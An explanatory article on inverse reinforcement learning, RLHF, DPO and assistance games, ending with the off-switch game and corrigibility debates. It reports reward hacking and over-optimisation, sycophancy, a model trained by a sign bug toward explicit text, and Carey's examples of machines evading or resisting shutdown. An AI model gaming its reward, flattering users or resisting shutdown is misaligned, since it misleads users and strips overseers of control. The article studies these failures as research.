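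2. The forward pass sends one imaginary unit of traffic from the starting point, divides it at every junction according to those probabilities, and records how much reaches each segment.

The recorded traffic gives the predicted use of each type of road. The algorithm compares this predicted use with the real trips, corrects the weights, and repeats both passes. Pittsburgh's network had over 300,000 segments, so to save time the researchers considered only a limited set of reasonably good routes. They believed this was the largest IRL problem anyone had attempted.

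### Google Maps

Fifteen years later, researchers at Google applied IRL to the same task worldwide. Their MDP had 200 million states, each a road segment, and the actions were the turns between them. They trained on 110 million trips that users made with navigation switched on, after removing trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths. The data for each segment included its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type.

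A problem of this size would not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers divided the map into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. Every trip belonged to one region, so the models could train in parallel. The researchers also simplified the map by merging each segment that had only one exit with the next one and splitting up the most complicated junctions. Together these changes made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no effect on the results.

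They then reduced the computation needed for planning with a new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning. Earlier IRL methods considered either every possible route, which is accurate but slow, or only the best one, which is fast but works poorly on noisy data. The new algorithm considers all the possibilities for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and assumes that the driver takes the best route from there on. It can find that route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths. With an infinite horizon it is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL, and with a horizon of 0 or 1 it reduces to two other, older methods. A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people may also plan this way, weighing the next few turns and approximating the rest.

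Training the final model took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over a large cluster. The researchers measured how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the user took, and compared the model with a baseline that chose the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, the relative gain was 24.1%, measured in nine metropolitan areas because two-wheeler data was not available globally.

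The tests in those nine areas also show where the gains came from:

| Method | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| New algorithm, reward based on road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| New algorithm, separate reward for every segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| New algorithm, neural network plus separate rewards | 50.3% | 55.6% |
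| Maximum-entropy IRL, neural network plus separate rewards | 50.1% | 54.9% |

The new algorithm was only slightly more accurate than maximum-entropy IRL with the same reward model, so its main benefit was speed. Much of the improvement came from giving every segment its own reward, and some of these rewards had little to do with what drivers value. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers used the road regularly. The model corrected for the map's mistake by learning a large positive reward for that segment. Such a reward helps with navigation but can't transfer to another road, and transfer was one of the main reasons for inferring a reward.

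The paper states that the policy "was successfully applied to a large scale setting in Google Maps" and that the final rewards serve live routing requests, which leaves open how many of the app's routes depend on the method. The accuracy figures come from trips recorded while users had navigation switched on, so the app's own suggestions may have influenced some of the routes that the model learned to imitate.

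IRL is therefore used elsewhere, and the circumstances that made it work in Google Maps are unusual. The road network is a complete model of the environment, in which a given left turn always leads to the same street. Users supply millions of demonstrations through their ordinary travel. The goal is narrow, because everyone wants to reach a known destination and the only question is how. The researchers could start from a reward that already worked fairly well and adjust it. Even so, they acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

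Learning a reward rather than a policy also had a practical advantage. A navigation policy needs different instructions for every destination, whereas one set of road rewards works for all of them. Google can compute the rewards once, store them in a database and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request. By contrast, a household robot has no complete model of what its actions will do, and datasets with millions of examples of people tidying a room are rare.

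### IRL for language models

Language models meet some of these conditions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), a survey, describes writing as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. Only the reward is missing, since the effect of each action is completely predictable, as on a road map, and demonstrations are plentiful. But there is no equivalent of Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the best essay. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 sequences of just ten tokens. Finding out how a model would behave under a new reward also requires retraining it.

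Researchers hoped that IRL could still improve on supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model only on text that the demonstrator wrote. In use, the model has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes, and one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar situation and so to more mistakes. According to a result in the survey, the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the answer's length, so an answer twice as long could contain four times as many.

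Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a remedy at Google DeepMind. Some of them had also worked on the Google Maps study. They found a version of IRL that avoids repeated planning and trains directly on the demonstrations. It minimises the usual loss for next-token prediction plus an extra term:

loss = −log π(a|s) + λ × (v(s) + log π(a|s) − γ × v(s′))²

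Here π(a|s) is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated token, and v is a learned estimate of how promising the text is before and after that token. The extra term links each token to its consequences for the rest of the text, and λ sets the term's strength. If λ is 0, only ordinary fine-tuning remains.

They tried this and other IRL methods on language models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, including versions of Google's PaLM 2. On tasks such as summarising news articles and solving school mathematics problems, IRL performed as well as ordinary fine-tuning or slightly better, and produced more varied answers. This is the clearest evidence of a frontier laboratory's interest in IRL for language models, but the models were small, and they do not claim that Google trained a product this way.

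Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, wanted to train a reward model without human comparisons. They collected about 68,000 demonstrations from GPT-4, fine-tuned a small model on them, and trained the reward model to prefer the fine-tuned model's answers to those the small model gave before fine-tuning. Both sets of answers came from nearly the same model, so the differences between them were more likely to be relevant to quality. If the reward model had instead been trained to distinguish GPT-4's demonstrations from the small model's original answers, it might have learned to recognise GPT-4's formatting or favourite verbs. A model trained on that reward would then pick up the mannerisms without the quality.

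A reward model trained on demonstrations selected the best of several answers, and GPT-4 compared its choices with those of a reward model trained on human preferences. The demonstration-based method won 42% of the comparisons and lost 23% on harmlessness prompts, and won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness prompts. This is respectable for a method that needs no preference comparisons, but GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, which may have favoured the method that imitated it. The models tested, GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, were also small even for 2024.

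Later work has tended to combine IRL with the standard recipe. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) used IRL to train separate reward models for seven categories of harmful request from a balanced set of demonstrations. They then trained the language model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another, and adjusted the rewards according to task difficulty. They report better safety than all the methods they compared it with, and no loss of usefulness.

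None of this has visibly changed how developers train frontier models. The main attraction of IRL is that it trains a model to match a demonstrator on text the model itself generates, but on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for its V4 model, does this with less compute. In distillation, the demonstrator is another model whose probability for every token is available, so developers don't need to infer a hidden reward from its behaviour.

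### Is RLHF already a form of IRL?

Some researchers would object that IRL is widely used under other names. Sun and van der Schaar argue in their survey that RLHF can be viewed as an IRL method because it infers people's objectives from their feedback. If RLHF counts as IRL, then IRL was the most successful technique from early alignment research.

The claim is weakest for supervised fine-tuning. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) showed that fine-tuning has the same mathematical objective as one way of matching a demonstrator's answers, but they classify it as behaviour cloning, which means direct imitation. Fine-tuning doesn't produce a reward, though one can always construct one afterwards by taking the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each answer. A maximum-entropy agent with that reward would behave exactly as the model already does. Much like the reward that gives the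 driver a point for whatever she does, this reward fits the behaviour perfectly but adds no information to the record of it.

RLHF has a better case, because it produces a reward. *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives RLHF's comparison model from the formula that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes. When a person chooses between two answers, the sum in the formula has two terms, and the probability of each answer depends only on the difference in reward. Someone who prefers one answer 73% of the time therefore reveals a reward gap of about 1, as does the driver who takes the motorway on 73% of trips.

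In the same paper, Li and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons in one training problem, with a weight, α, for the demonstrations. If α is above zero, the reward has to be one that would lead a fully trained model to reproduce the demonstrations, so the algorithm must solve a planning problem at every update to work out what such a model would do. If α is zero, the method is RLHF, and the problem splits into two independent parts: fitting a reward to the comparisons, and training the model on that reward. Fitting the reward then only requires predicting which answer people chose, without solving a planning problem at each update.

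Li and colleagues found that using both kinds of data worked better than RLHF, especially when good comparisons were scarce, so developers may be giving up some performance for simplicity. The survey adds that most people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one, which is another reason to rely on comparisons.

RLHF and IRL therefore share a model of human choice, but only IRL tries to find a reward that explains how someone acts in pursuit of their own goals. These derivations show that the two methods are mathematically related, but not that one came from the other, because they date from 2024 and 2025, when RLHF was already standard.

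## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can demonstrate the task. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a simulated one-legged robot, but almost anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore asked people to compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and trained the agent on a reward inferred from their choices.

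Lambert traces the basic idea to TAMER, a system that learned a reward from people's scores for an agent's actions. Christiano and colleagues credit several earlier papers that learned from comparisons, but those papers dealt with much smaller problems and often relied on hand-written features. In their 2017 paper, they made the method work with deep neural networks, on tasks where an agent needs far more practice than any person could supervise.

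### Clips, choices and a reward model

The agent starts with a random policy and never sees the task's true reward. Three processes then run side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
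3. The reward model, a neural network, adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices collected so far.

The third process needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. The formula is the one for taxi routes with only two options, so a gap of 1 again predicts a 73% preference for the clip with the higher reward, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

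The training procedure fits the reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's choice. If the model predicted a 73% preference for one clip, the loss is 0.31 when the person chooses that clip and 1.31 when they choose the other. In the second case, the procedure narrows the gap between the two rewards. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a choice was random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

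"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent scores. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting each clip's true score. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

The original system also averaged the predictions of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. It asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the three models disagreed most.

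### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. They also tried a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of its comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was higher for behaviour that usually leads to success.

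The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agent learned a good deal in most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the same algorithm trained on the true score. Overtaking is hard to discover by chance, and the human judges rewarded any progress towards it.

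An average comparison took three to five seconds, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Teaching the backflip, for which nobody had a reward function, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. These results are promising but imprecise, because each experiment with human judges was run only once and the researchers supplied some of the comparisons themselves, including those for the backflip.

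In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the resulting reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, and played the same volley over and over. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also described its method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences. On this view, developers adopted a much reduced version of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning rather than the full method.

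### From Atari to summaries

Two years later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took the first step towards language models by applying the method to GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters. They argued that reward learning would have to work in language to be useful, because people express complicated values in language. Their labellers saw the start of a passage and picked the best of four continuations.

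Only 5,000 human comparisons were needed to train a model on simple matters of style. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

Summarization went less well. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from its source. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but this reflects the labelling more than the model's ability. Copied sentences are quick to check and usually true, so a labeller in a hurry could reward copying. Taking the first three sentences of the post did slightly better than the model.

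In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put most of their effort into the labelling. They trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the results. Labellers came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The final dataset contained about 65,000 comparisons.

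People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to the original human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Longer summaries explain some of the benefit, but after adjusting for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons about 65% of the time. Spending the same amount of labelling time on high-quality demonstrations was too expensive, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons make better use of labellers' time.

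### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, moved from one task to nearly everything that OpenAI's customers asked for. Their model, InstructGPT, started from GPT-3, and about 40 contractors supplied the judgements. Training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 training prompts of this kind.
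2. For 33,000 other prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this was a cheap way to collect comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to the pairs.
3. The researchers trained the fine-tuned model against this reward model on 31,000 prompts, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

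Contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Between models of equal size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

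Human comparisons account for only part of the improvement over GPT-3. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and two simpler methods, a better prompt and then fine-tuning on demonstrations, each made it follow them better without a reward model. Training on comparisons improved on both methods and used a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining.

Ouyang and colleagues trace their method to the 2017 work. They note that it was first used with simple robots and Atari games, and they call their own work a direct application of it to language models. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection.

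### The objective and its KL penalty

The quantity that InstructGPT's third step maximises has three terms:

average of [ r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] + η × average of ln π(text)

In the first term, x is a prompt, y is an answer the model generates during training, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. This term alone would be the 2017 objective applied to text.

The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. Here π is the probability that the current model gives to its answer, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model, saved at the end of the first step, gives to the same answer.

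The third term rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, and η sets its weight. (Ouyang and colleagues write γ, the usual symbol for a discount factor.) They added the term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They called this loss an alignment tax and warned that developers might not adopt a method with a high one. Adding the term removed most of the tax and worked better than raising β. The earlier papers by Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. used only the first two terms.

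The KL penalty can still allow a large change in the model. In the larger of Stiennon and colleagues' two main models, the divergence reached 14, so a typical summary from the trained model was e¹⁴, or over a million, times as likely as under the reference model. Over 40 tokens, this is a factor of only about 1.4 per token. With β at 0.05, the penalty was 0.7, less than the reward gap of 1 that predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring summary.

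Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the model from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, the labellers judged only style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent.

The penalty does not make the goal a good one, as a bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code showed. The bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model kept writing natural English but was now trained to get the lowest ratings. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

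### What changed on the way

The papers document some of the changes between 2017 and 2022 much better than others.

| | Games and robots, 2017 | Language models, 2019–2022 | How well documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Long series of actions | One answer to one prompt | Stated outright |
| Starting policy | Random | Pretrained model, held back by a KL penalty | Stated, with reasons |
| Timing of feedback | Throughout training | Mostly large batches | Stated, with reasons |
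| Choice of comparisons | Pairs on which the reward models disagree | No such rule | Visible in the methods, without a reason |
| Number of reward models | Three, averaged | One | Visible in the methods, without a reason |

Ouyang and colleagues describe the shorter tasks as a "bandit environment", in which every episode ends after one answer. The algorithm still treats each token as a step, but nothing the model writes affects the next prompt.

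The move to collecting comparisons in batches is the most fully explained change. Ziegler and colleagues at first collected comparisons continuously, as in the 2017 work, and got their best summaries that way. But a bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and the parts were hard to test separately. By the time they detected a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from the bad data. They recommended collecting a batch of comparisons, training the reward model, then training the policy, and repeating the cycle. Stiennon and colleagues roughly followed this procedure.

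Active query selection fell out of use without anyone announcing it. Ziegler and colleagues mention it as something that would suit batches. Stiennon and colleagues write that they had no systematic plan for choosing which models' summaries to compare and did what seemed best at the time. Yet *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey of work on agents, still called the choice of queries a key aspect of learning from preferences. One likely reason for the decline of active selection is that, in the 2017 paper, choosing pairs by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks.

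The practice of averaging several reward models also disappeared. Stiennon and colleagues trained three to ten versions of their reward model from different random starting points, because the results varied, and kept only the best one, although they could have averaged them. Their description of the method doesn't explain this choice. The extra computation needed to run several models is a plausible reason, because each reward model was now a large language model.

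The technique counts as carried over because none of these features was its central step, which is to fit a reward model to people's choices and train a policy on it. It could work without a multi-step environment because a reward model can score a paragraph as easily as a clip of a robot.

### Direct preference optimisation

The method lost another part in 2023. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the objective with its KL penalty, for which mathematicians already knew the best possible policy:

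π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the earlier example, the polite and curt answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the polite answer's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the curt one's by 1. After rescaling, the model gives the polite answer 88% of the time.

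In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by turning the formula round, to find the reward that would make a given model optimal:

r(x, y) = β × ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β × ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. For the model that is polite 88% of the time, the difference is 0.5 × ln(0.88/0.5) − 0.5 × ln(0.12/0.5), which recovers the reward gap of 1.

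The language model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer. DPO computes the difference in implied reward between the two answers in each pair and adjusts the model so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives a higher probability to the person's choice. If people chose the polite answer in 73% of comparisons, training would move the model directly towards 88% polite. The adjustment is larger for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

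In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation. It also needs no new samples from the model during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that DPO keeps the KL constraint, which is built into the loss through the reference model.

According to Lambert, the first influential DPO models appeared only in late 2023, after developers found that the method needs a lower learning rate. DPO then dominated openly published recipes through 2024. Reinforcement learning is still used, though Lambert admits that its advantage over DPO is hard to quantify. A developer who uses only DPO has dropped half of the central step of the 2017 method. But DPO is plainly a descendant of RLHF, since its derivation begins with the RLHF objective and it keeps the comparisons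 and the Bradley–Terry model.

### AI judges and automatic checks

Other changes since 2022 affect the source of the reward. In AI feedback, a language model compares the answers using written criteria, and the rest of the method stays the same. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the judging model has typically learned from human feedback itself. Human choices then still shape the result indirectly.

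Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with an automatic check. Lambert and his colleagues coined the term in 2024 for the small final stage of training their Tülu 3 model. The training used about a million preference pairs but only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

DeepSeek-R1, released soon afterwards, reversed the emphasis. Its developers ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until the model stopped improving, collected about 800,000 answers from that model and other sources for further fine-tuning, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. They used preference-based reward models only in that last round, for general requests without checkable answers. The reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the time used for pretraining.

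No frontier developer publishes the share of its post-training that rests on human comparisons. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that companies called reward models central to their results but released very little about them. The system cards of 2026 disclose hardly any more, and those that mention human preferences give no quantities. The published recipes suggest that developers use automated checks to teach mathematics, programming and other work with a right answer, and use preferences to shape tone, helpfulness and other qualities that no program can test. Human comparisons probably account for a small and shrinking part of the compute, but they still influence much of what users notice.

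### Over-optimisation, flattery and other failures

Training can push a policy towards answers that the reward model misjudges. Stiennon and colleagues measured this by training models with progressively weaker KL penalties and asking labellers to judge their summaries. At first, higher predicted rewards came with better summaries. Beyond a certain point, predicted rewards kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less.

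This is the reward hacking described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but with a learned reward instead of a hand-written one. Lambert regards it as inevitable when the target is a reward model. The KL penalty limits the harm from the reward model's errors but doesn't remove them, and fresh comparisons of the current model's answers can correct some of them. A hand-written reward is not necessarily safer. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimizing for ROUGE, a standard formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human one, stopped improving summaries sooner and at a lower quality than optimizing for their reward model did.

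Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, can arise even when the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly, because the raters themselves favour answers that agree with them. More comparisons from the same people only reinforce this bias. The early papers record milder cases of the same problem. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded copying. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model was biased towards length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the better version higher only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human judges. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions because they had told contractors to reward humility.

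InstructGPT also answered questions as if their false premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this apparent sycophancy to a shortage of such questions in the training data, and proposed having people search for prompts that make the model fail. Ziegler and colleagues suggested having labellers describe what is wrong with one summary instead of choosing between two flawed ones. Automatic checks, where they exist, avoid the problem altogether.

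Another weakness is that the preferences come from particular people. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, they agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the contractors' preferences, the researchers' instructions and the customers' requests, not to human values in general. They suggest building models that different groups could adapt to their own preferences.

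"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" describes InstructGPT's obedience as perhaps its greatest limitation. In most cases the model did what the user asked even if it could cause harm, and when told to be toxic it was more toxic than GPT-3. It behaved this way because the contractors who labeled its training data put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when the two conflicted. Later developers also collected comparisons about harmlessness, which required no change to the method.

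Comparisons also fail when people can't tell which answer is better. Stiennon and colleagues proposed training AI systems to help with the judging, and OpenAI tried a version of this on summaries of whole books. Ouyang and colleagues concede that by working on current models, they don't directly face the problems that would arise with systems more capable than their judges. In 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Casper, Davies and colleagues, reviewed such weaknesses at length. Its 32 authors include Dragan and Hadfield-Menell, who had helped invent cooperative inverse reinforcement learning seven years earlier.

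## Assistance games, where the machine is unsure of the goal

A language model trained with RLHF finishes learning what people want before anyone uses it, then acts as if its goal were settled. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two colleagues proposed in 2016, the machine learns the goal from a person while helping them. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

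### Two players, one reward

An assistance game extends a Markov decision process to two players, a human and a machine. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward at each step:

R(s, a_H, a_M; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_M are the actions of the human and the machine, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The machine starts with a prior probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it observes the human's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximize expected discounted reward.

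Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in using ordinary IRL for this purpose. The first is that the robot would adopt the person's reward as its own, so a robot that saw someone make coffee every morning would learn to want coffee for itself instead of learning to bring her some. In an assistance game, the machine's goal is always to increase the human's reward, and learning only changes its estimate of how to do that. The second fault is that IRL assumes the person acts as efficiently as she would alone, but if she knows a robot is learning from her, she may do better to teach it.

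In an example from the same paper, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would learn only that she prefers paperclips. If it had started out treating every degree of preference as equally likely, it would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The shared reward gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither has to be a separate goal.

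The robot also has to recognise when it is being taught. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot stacking blocks into one of two shapes. The next block must go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the second. Suppose the person wants the first shape, the robot gives that only a 30% chance, and she puts her block at the side. An IRL robot calculates that she would certainly do this if she wanted the first shape and would do it half the time if she wanted the second. Its estimate rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%, so it builds the wrong shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing she does can change the result. A robot that expects her to teach reasons that she would have put the block on top if she wanted the second shape, so it concludes at once that she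 wants the first.

People also reveal what they want when they write a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of the intended one, assuming that it works well in the environments the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass, and tests it on a map without lava. A penalty for lava would have made no difference on that map, so the robot can't infer whether she would want one. On a new map with lava, it plans cautiously and goes around, while a robot that took the reward literally would drive straight through. The same reasoning would protect a vase if the designer had tested her robot only in rooms without vases, though it would also keep the robot away from harmless new things. As in IRL, the inference takes a lot of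 computation, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each alternative reward.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used a tiny assistance game to study whether a machine would let a person turn it off. A machine with a fixed goal normally has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the machine is considering a single action and has three options: act at once, bypassing the switch; turn itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off. Only the human knows what the action is worth to her.

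Suppose the machine gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the machine waits and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and the value of waiting falls to 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 6 − 10e. Waiting is better than acting at once as long as e is below 0.4.

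If the machine is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it defers only if she errs less than 5% of the time. When a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, the machine defers whenever she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A machine that has learned a lot about her preferences will therefore defer less often. This is sometimes right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

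The machine defers because it treats being switched off as information. If she decided by coin toss whether to press the switch, waiting would be worth 1 in the first example, half as much as acting. The result therefore depends on how the machine expects people to err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, using the same kind of formula as for the taxi drivers' choice of routes. Someone who errs 10% of the time when the stakes are 10 would then err about 1% of the time when they are 20, and 45% of the time when they are 1. If people really behave this way, deference is more attractive for the decisions that matter most. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to people who are irrational in other ways.

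Designers can't simply make the machine very unsure of the goal to secure its deference. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more willing to defer but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

The calculation uses the machine's own probabilities, which may be mistaken. Suppose the machine is 95% sure that an action is good when the evidence supports only 60%, and the human errs 10% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5, so it acts. Using the 60% figure, acting is worth only 2 and waiting is worth 5.

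*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programming error can make the problem impossible for the human to correct. In its example, the human's preference, θ, is either 0 or 1, and an action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, so it is worth either 2 or −50. A programmer types a plus sign instead of the minus, so the machine values the action at 2 or 54 and chooses it over a safe alternative worth 1, whatever it believes about θ. The human's instructions, including an order to shut down, can only change the machine's beliefs about θ, so they can't stop it.

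Carey then gave the machine a hard-coded rule to obey the shutdown order. The rule worked until he also gave the machine a route that avoided the places where the order could reach it. A large reward for shutting down made even the correctly programmed machine shut itself down. Compensating the machine for exactly what it would lose by shutting down also failed if avoiding the button brought even a small benefit. He concluded that an off switch should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, because the switch is meant to work when other parts of the system have failed.

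Defenders of assistance games reply that every method fails if someone implements it wrongly. In a comment below *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 online essay by Freedman and Gleave, one of the two makes this point and adds that, as far as he knows, the inventors of CIRL never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. *The Off-Switch Game* does warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. Another commenter suggests including many different models in the prior, so that it is less likely to leave out the true one. The defenders' reply is a fair defence of the theorem, but they concede Carey's main point, since a designer who could rule out such errors would have much less need of an off switch. Carey thought that an assistance game could probably accommodate a verified shutdown module.

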